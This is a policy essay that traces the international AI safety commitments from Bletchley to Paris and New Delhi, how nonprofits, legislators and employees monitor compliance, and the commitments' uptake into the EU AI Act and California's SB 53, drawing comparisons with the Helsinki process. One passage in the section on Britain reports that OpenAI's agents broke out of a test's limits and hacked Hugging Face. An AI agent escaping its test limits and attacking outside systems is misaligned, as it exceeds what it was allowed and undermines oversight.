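Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu also signed, although China's government had not signed the ministers' statement. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

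The companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the time of the Paris summit. The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what they would do:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them;
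- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting it from theft;
- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold.

In the extreme case, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot reduce the risk enough. No government has promised anything as definite in a summit declaration.

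For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that can guide someone with a basic science degree through making a known biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company adds filters and tests again. If the model still gives useful help, and nothing else the company tries reduces the risk, the commitment rules out releasing it.

The signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". An outsider could therefore compare a company's conduct with its published rules, much as the Moscow group compared Soviet conduct with the Final Act. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and can revise its approach later if it publishes the change and its reasons. In the invented example, the company could raise the threshold to a model that guides someone with no training,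 and it would still have kept its promise as long as it announced and explained the change.

### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from France's AI Action Summit, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a later total of 64.

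The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, apparently for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his summit speech against excessive regulation. A British government spokesperson complained that the text was not practical enough on global governance.

Most of the Paris statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and development. The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study the effects on work. They also listed their discussion of AI and energy among the steps taken "to deliver on these priorities". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The companies' frameworks were due at this meeting, but the signatories did not record which companies had published one or judge the contents.

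The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has far more supporters. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran.

The signatories agreed on very little, and it is hard to see how a government could violate what they did agree on. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. On social empowerment, the signatories "take note of the development of a voluntary and collaborative platform", which does not commit them to building or using it. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks.

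### The texts compared

The table sets these texts beside the features that made the Final Act useful.

| Text | Most specific act promised | Role for individuals | Duty to publicise | Review of compliance | What each side wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final Act, 1975 | Faster decisions and lower fees for divided families | To "know and act upon" their rights | Publish the text widely | Belgrade, 1977 | Accepted borders for one side, human contacts for the other |
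| Bletchley, 2023 | Support a research network | None; civil society should work with governments | None | None; another meeting in 2024 | Safety cooperation; help for developing countries |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Work towards proposals on thresholds by the Paris summit | None; civil society can help | None | None | Much the same |
| Seoul companies, 2024 | Publish a framework; stop if risks stay too high | Outsiders encouraged to report flaws | Report publicly on implementation, with exceptions | A deadline, but no reviewer | No exchange in the text |
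| Paris, 2025 | Launch a platform and study jobs and energy | None | None | None; "follow up" at other events | Wider access to AI; support for open models |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | None | None | None | Wider access to AI |

The companies' promise to publish is stronger than the Final Act's in one respect, because it requires them to report on their own conduct. The CSCE states had to circulate the text of the Act, but they did not have to publish figures on refused exit visas. The companies may withhold information that would increase risk if published, or commercial secrets if revealing them would do more harm than good. Each company decides for itself what to withhold, though it should still share those details with trusted bodies such as its own government.

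The last column may matter most. At Bletchley, governments wrote about catastrophic risk and about helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Both sides got passages they wanted, but neither subject depends on the other. A government that ignores the safety passages keeps its claim to technical help. In the CSCE, by contrast, Moscow could have lost the disarmament conference it wanted if it had refused to agree on human rights in Madrid.

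### From safety to impact

The focus of the summits has also changed. The word "safety" appears twelve times in the body of the Bletchley Declaration, four times in the Paris statement (two of them in references to the earlier summits), and not at all in the New Delhi declaration. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text uses the term "frontier". Word counts are a crude measure, but trade reporters noticed the same change. GRIP titled its report on Paris *From AI safety to AI action*, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described New Delhi as a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

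There are good reasons for a broader agenda. Most countries have no frontier developer to supervise, and their governments reasonably care more about whether their schools and hospitals will be able to use AI at all. A summit only about the dangers of models built in a few rich countries would probably attract fewer governments. The broader agenda also led the United States and China to endorse the same text again.

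But it makes it harder for promises to build on each other. In the CSCE, the promise on family cases became stricter at Madrid and again at Vienna, so monitors could hold governments to more each time. The AI texts moved in this direction between Bletchley, where governments encouraged companies to be open about their plans, and Seoul, where they agreed to work on thresholds with a deadline, but governments then stopped making their promises stricter. Anyone quoting a government's promise on dangerous models is now better off using the May 2024 text than the February 2026 one.

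The older texts arguably still stand, since the Paris signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul and no later summit withdrew anything. But the New Delhi signatories mentioned neither meeting, and Oscar Schachter's warning that nonbinding agreements can lapse when enough of the parties ignore them applies here.

The signatories also change from summit to summit, which makes it harder to hold governments to the declarations. On the published lists, only 19 countries and the EU signed all four of the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial, Paris and New Delhi texts, counting New Zealand's late signature. China and the United States, which have most of the leading developers, are not among the 19, because China did not sign in Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris. Anyone can hold China to what it signed at Bletchley about catastrophic harm, but not to the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds.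 The Final Act had the same 35 signatories throughout the Cold War reviews, so any delegate in Belgrade could quote any line of it to any other.

### The institutes and the Report

Two initiatives from the Bletchley summit have outlasted the wording of its declaration. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government announced what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body to test models and do research. It also announced a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Other countries set up their own institutes, and leaders at the Seoul summit agreed to connect them in a network.

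Several of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, and said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names reflect what governments wanted to emphasise, but model testing continued, which matters more than the names for monitoring whether promises are kept.

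The institutes study what models can do. If testers find that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, someone still has to compare that result with the company's own threshold to judge whether it kept its promise, and publish the comparison. The Seoul commitments do not give this job to the institutes. The companies only agreed to take outside evaluations into account as appropriate. An institute that needs a developer's cooperation to see a model before its release also has a reason to be discreet.

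Bengio's project became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out before Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It does not recommend policies or assess whether each government has kept its promises.

So both the institutes and the Report review knowledge rather than compliance. Their work is still useful, because nobody can establish that a model has crossed a threshold without a reliable way to measure it. The Moscow group could document a refused exit visa without such measurements, but even a developer may be unsure whether its model could help a novice build a weapon.

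### The United Nations, Beijing and the White House

The UN General Assembly set up two further bodies in August 2025, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to both. The panel's 40 members are to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Dialogue, a forum for governments and others, first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, said there that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

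Both bodies deal only with non-military uses. Unlike the summits, the Dialogue is a regular meeting open to every UN member, so a government could use it to ask another about an earlier promise. But the Assembly did not assign it to review such promises.

The United States and China have a separate arrangement. After President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government called it the China–US AI dialogue. The incident channel is more like the Final Act's provisions on giving notice of large military manoeuvres than its human-rights provisions. Each government wants to avoid misreading the other, so each has a reason to keep the channel working even if relations are poor. But an exchange between officials is unlikely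 to give outsiders much to quote.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. An auditor would examine what a company does, which neither the institutes nor the International AI Safety Report was set up to do. Much would depend on whether the auditors publish their findings, because monitors can't use a report that only the company's board sees.

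### The Paris Call

Safety returned to the centre of an international text on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, in person and by video. The meeting, which the US treasury secretary attended, ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. This text is separate from the February 2025 summit statement. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the safe development of advanced AI as a "common responsibility". The Canadian government published the text as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed.

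ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of the contents. Developers promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and build mechanisms for shutting models down. Governments, developers and researchers will create a common evaluation framework with the help of the renamed network of institutes. The tests will cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control over AI systems. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a public repository, in a standard format, and improve how they report serious incidents.

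Unlike the summit declarations, the Call includes a plan for governments to open secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This gives individuals a role, although a narrower one than Orlov claimed, because confidential reports go to a government and not to the public.

Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, partly to give companies legal certainty. This is closer to a bargain, because developers accept outside testing and may get something they want. But the account does not describe either promise as conditional on the other.

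The French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response. This overstates the Call's novelty, since companies had already joined governments in the Bletchley statement on testing and made detailed commitments of their own at Seoul. But the promise to build shutdown mechanisms goes beyond the Seoul text.

CeSIA, a French AI-safety group, objected that the Call lacks a means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué specified neither penalties nor a timetable. The missing timetable is probably the more serious weakness. The Final Act had no penalties either, but it set a date for the first review. Without a date for the public repository, for example, nobody can show that the signatories are late.

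### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists it as the fifth in the series and gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and to make its use trustworthy, responsible and safe, which puts safety back on the agenda.

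Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle-physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of overall coordination of the 2027 Geneva AI summit. The main event should cost about six million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) draws on early consultations that included a round table and 55 written submissions.

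NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) paraphrases Rösti as wanting the summit to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue. Such processes could include regular reviews of earlier promises, but they could equally be another series of conferences.

Some Swiss politicians want more from the Geneva AI summit. In Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, the Green member of parliament Gerhard Andrey complains that developers still largely test their own models. He calls for independent testing centres and an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy and large banks. Members of every parliamentary group backed a motion demanding greater ambition and the money to pay for it. Andrey writes that the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament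 accept the motion.

Governments will have other occasions to ask each other what happened to the thresholds they discussed in Seoul. Britain plans to make AI a leading topic of its G20 presidency in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva, in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

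## Who holds signatories to their AI commitments

The governments at Seoul assigned no one to check whether companies kept the promises they made there. A few nonprofit groups and academics check anyway, as the Moscow Helsinki Group did for the Final Act. The work is much safer than it was in 1976, but good evidence is harder to get. Villagers and former prisoners brought the Moscow group their own documents, while people who monitor AI companies depend mostly on what the companies publish.

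### Twelve frameworks out of twenty

In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and four more joined later. This is the simplest Seoul promise to check, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the companies that have published one. Twelve of the twenty had done so by 9 December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025).

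METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a frontier AI safety policy: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Inflection AI in the United States. IBM had only summarised how it already managed AI, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by the time the companies signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI released theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft. This timing is the best evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. Some of the six might have written a framework anyway, but they had no other obvious reason to publish in the same month.

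The count does not measure the quality of the frameworks. METR compares their contents but warns that listing a document is not an endorsement. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded each company's framework against the commitments on a website called the Seoul Tracker.

### An audit of promises to the White House

Seven companies had made eight similar voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, the year before Seoul. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

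Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024, accepting only public documents that the company itself had released. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

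The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. Companies did best on indicators that required little of them.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
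| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information on risks through such a forum | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company had reason to describe what its models can do, because that helps sell them. All 16 also got credit for belonging to a consortium run by the American AI safety institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models.

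Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, with eleven at zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, and the company scores they describe fit the lower figure.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft in detail. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from investigators.

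The study cannot show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. But the six build the kind of model the commitments were about, while several of the others mostly don't, so the six may already have been doing more of this work. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a promise, companies should report what they did to keep it. This would make an audit easier, but a company could still list things it had always planned to do.

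### Report cards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, grades companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and companies' answers to a voluntary survey.

| Company | Made the Seoul commitments | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
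| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | F | No |

Companies that had made the Seoul commitments received both the best and the worst grades. Mistral, a signatory, scored below DeepSeek, which never signed. A signature is therefore weak evidence of a company's safety practices unless someone follows up on it.

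The index covers much more than the Seoul promises, including present-day harms and how companies govern themselves, so a low grade does not prove a breach. Its reviewers also start from a particular view of the danger, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several are prominent campaigners for caution. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. That objection is fair for some of the indicators, but Mistral's lack of a framework is documented.

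Companies seem to notice the grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He has an interest in saying so, but the number of replies gives his claim some support. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that few companies wanted to take part at first, and that five did so for the first time in the December 2025 edition. The number was still five in July 2026.

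Research on an older index suggests that grades may help campaigners more directly than they change companies. The index, Ranking Digital Rights, has scored technology and telecommunications firms on users' rights since 2015. In a 2024 study cited by Wang and colleagues, Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups. Kogen found that the scores gave social movements simple, newsworthy information they could use.

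### Google and the missing report

The closest thing so far to a Helsinki complaint about AI concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model Google released on 25 March 2025. Google said the model beat its rivals on standard tests "by meaningful margins" but did not publish a safety report with it.

Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than anything then available. Fortune (2025) wrote that the new model almost certainly qualified. In the Seoul commitments, companies had agreed to report publicly on their work and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in assessing a model's risks. The commitments set no deadline for the report, though most readers would expect it by the time people were using the model.

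On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had run safety tests, and that it would publish the results when the model left the experimental stage. But Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card, a short account of how a model works and how it performed in tests. It did not mention outside testers. Twelve days later, Google added 17 pages of results showing significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. This version mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* complains that the technical reports of the next two months did not name them either, or say whether any government had been involved.

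PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its British volunteers emailed their representatives, and on 29 August the group released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with 60 signatures. The signatories came from both houses of the British parliament and from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and included a former defence secretary and the bishop of Oxford. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) cites the Seoul commitments by paragraph, much as a Helsinki group would have cited Basket III. It asks Google to do three things:

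- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they did it.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers, among them Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined its models. Google also gave TIME the names of three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said the British institute had received the model only after the public release.

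This answered a question Google had avoided since April, and it made the company look worse, because an institute that receives a model after the public does cannot warn anyone before release. But Google may not have broken the Seoul text on this point, since companies had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The stronger charge is that for five months Google did not say whether a government had taken part, even when journalists asked.

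Google handled its next big release, Gemini 3, differently. In its launch announcement of 18 November 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), the company said it had given the British institute early access and named the same three testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month, gives results for each kind of severe risk, including results from outside testers. But its account of the chemical, biological and nuclear tests refers only to "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader cannot tell who ran which tests.

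The campaigners got most of what they wanted for one model, but not the general timetable they had asked for. It is unclear whether they caused the change, since the launch announcement does not mention their letter. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August 2025, and Google had signed the accompanying code of practice. The Gemini 3 report uses the phrase "systemic risk", a term from the European law. The letter and the law, which is enforceable by fines, probably both encouraged the change.

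Like Google, OpenAI was late with a report, taking the same 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool in February 2025. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". xAI launched Grok 4 in July and had released no safety report for it when the letter came out in August. PauseAI chose Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gave the company some reason to listen to members of the British parliament.

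### A reluctant sponsor

The monitors of the 1970s needed a government that would repeat their complaints. Britain was the natural candidate to do this for AI, since it had co-hosted the Seoul summit and its institute had the technical knowledge. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked for the government's view of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that she expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers. She welcomed Google's latest framework but did not assess the company's conduct. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions, includes the exchange in *Google* (2025).

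A more pointed question in January 2026 was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release, as Google had with Gemini 3. Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would not provide "a running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The one public body likely to know whether several companies kept a promise will not tell the public, though it may need to be discreet to get access. In the 1970s the Helsinki Commission gave Congress a way around this kind of official discretion.

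Parliament has shown some interest in a similar role. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), bases the question on the incident and does not mention Seoul. A committee can embarrass a minister, but it has no monitoring staff like the one Fenwick and Case created in Washington.

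### Employees

Only people inside a company can check whether it has kept some of its promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. The following year, people familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received close to that much, which no outside tracker could have discovered from published documents.

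OpenAI employees who might speak up had a financial reason to stay quiet. Until May 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

On 4 June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards and regulators, and to let staff go public if those channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

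The letter cites the Bletchley Declaration in a footnote as evidence that governments accept AI could do catastrophic harm, but it does not accuse anyone of breaking a summit promise. The letter's signatories did not trust all companies to share information voluntarily, so they had little reason to rely on another set of voluntary promises.

More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed another letter that September. They urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models. They too cited the danger and the companies' ability to run such tests. Newsom vetoed the bill.

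These letters depend less on a summit declaration than the dissidents' petitions did on the Final Act, which weakens the comparison with Helsinki. Orlov could not safely argue that Soviet rule was wrong, but the Final Act let him claim to be asking only that the government keep its word. An American engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can say so directly. A summit declaration adds some authority to the engineer's argument but does much less to protect the person making it.

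### Withdrawn pledges

Anthropic built its reputation for caution partly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

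Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by arguing that it would help nobody if the company stopped while its rivals carried on. A pause by one company could make things worse if it left the least careful developers in front. But a promise to stop is only useful when stopping goes against the developer's interests, and a developer in a close race can almost always say that it lacks a significant lead.

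The Seoul promise to stop has no exception for competition. But the commitments allow changes that a company announces and explains, and Anthropic did both. An outsider can therefore say that Anthropic followed the agreed procedure while giving up much of the substance.

In April 2025 OpenAI had already given itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that all four companies had reversed their bans on military work.

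The monitors noticed these changes quickly because the companies had published them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, so anyone can see what the company removed. The reviewers called the retreats "moving goalposts", yet Anthropic kept its C+ and first place in the July 2026 index. The grade covers many things besides the pledge, and Anthropic's rivals had weakened their pledges too, so no company gained a clear advantage by being stricter.

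So far, companies that broke or withdrew a pledge have faced bad publicity and some awkward correspondence. Those that missed the deadline for a framework remain on the list of Seoul signatories. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, warned that under voluntary rules companies could pick and choose which guidelines to follow. She has mostly been right, though companies have been fairly consistent in their choices, keeping many of the promises to publish information and weakening the promises to stop.

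### Promises that became law

Voluntary commitments can also matter by giving legislators a text to copy. Similar wording in a law would not by itself prove copying, because legislators, companies and summit diplomats were all listening to the same experts.

The European Union's AI Act appears to borrow from the Bletchley Declaration. Recital 110 of the Act repeats the declaration's warning of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and attributes the concern to "international approaches". A recital explains a law without imposing duties, but this is unusually clear evidence that wording from a summit text reached a binding one. The Act's duties to test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents cannot have come from the Seoul commitments, because companies announced those on 21 May 2024, the day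 the member states gave the Act its final approval.

The Act left the details to a code of practice, whose drafters had to take international approaches into account. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report that began at Bletchley, had chaired one of the working groups. Ideas from the summits therefore probably influenced the code, though his views on AI risk predate both.

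In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill Newsom had vetoed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect in January 2027. The table compares the laws' main duties with what companies promised at Seoul.

| Practice | Seoul commitments | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
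| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Publish it | Give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Outside testing | Explain any role for outsiders | Normally required, and reported to the AI Office | Publish the extent of it | Much as in California |
| Serious incidents | Not promised | Report them | Report them within 15 days | Report them within 72 hours |
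| Stopping if risks stay too high | Promised | Required | Not required | Not required |

The American laws made the promise to publish legally binding, but not the promise to stop. New York's legislature originally voted to ban releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

SB 53's opening findings state that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, as an industry best practice, but do not credit Seoul. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it likewise said that the requirements matched what it and other leading developers already did. Most likely, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind started the practice, the Seoul commitments spread it to more companies, and California then made it compulsory for the largest ones. If so, Seoul helped by making the bill look ordinary. That effect is hard to document, but it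 would have been useful to a legislator whose last attempt was vetoed.

Something similar may have happened in China. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the Seoul commitments "are reflected in" safety commitments by Chinese companies, though again the Chinese commitments could resemble the Seoul ones without being derived from them.

SB 53 settles part of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro by requiring a developer to publish its report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment, so a company could still call a release experimental, though it would have trouble making that case about an app with hundreds of millions of users.

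The law also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel inside the company. This is less than *A Right to Warn* proposed, because it leaves out most other staff and does not cover going to the press. The EU opened its own channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025.

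But SB 53 did not preserve Anthropic's promise to pause. In December 2025, the company had published a separate framework to comply with the law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which it was free to rewrite two months later. A company may also change the framework that the law covers, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Monitors have already tried to use the law. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI denied the violation and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can take a company to court, whereas a complaint about a voluntary promise would have ended with the denial. The maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation, which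 is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law's main duties cover. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act.

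## Whether a delayed effect could work for AI

Kleinwächter (2018), in *Can the Helsinki Process of the 1970s Be a Source of Inspiration*, proposed a worldwide Conference on Security and Cooperation in Cyberspace, modeled on the Helsinki process and designed for the internet as a whole. The conference would draft its own "Final Act", in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts would all make legally nonbinding commitments. A UN working group had counted more than 600 policy questions that involve the internet. Kleinwächter sorted such questions into four baskets: cybersecurity, the digital economy (which included AI as one item), human rights and technology.

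He admired how the CSCE linked its baskets, so that each side could accept terms it disliked in return for something it wanted. He quotes a British foreign minister's warning from 1972 that "without eggs in basket 3, there will be no eggs in basket 1".

Kleinwächter also says his conference would have to differ from Helsinki by covering the whole world and offering something to developing countries and to powers such as China, Brazil and India. Private groups would take part alongside governments, and the talks would run through many existing forums. Using many forums would probably remove the feature he admired in Helsinki, where Moscow could not accept the border clauses without Basket III because the same governments were negotiating both and any of them could withhold consent. If internet security and human rights stay in separate forums that only report to each other, a government can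 walk out of one without losing anything in the other.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) applies the Final Act to AI, but as a precedent for military confidence-building. It lists the Act with the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and considers their lessons for the new US–China channel for AI incidents. Such measures can work at once, without dissidents to press governments to comply. Washington used the hotline to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election.

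These measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, the successor to the Final Act's military provisions. A study of uncrewed weapons by the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that successful confidence-building measures had been rare. But according to War on the Rocks, a rival's departure from expected behaviour can at least serve as an early warning.

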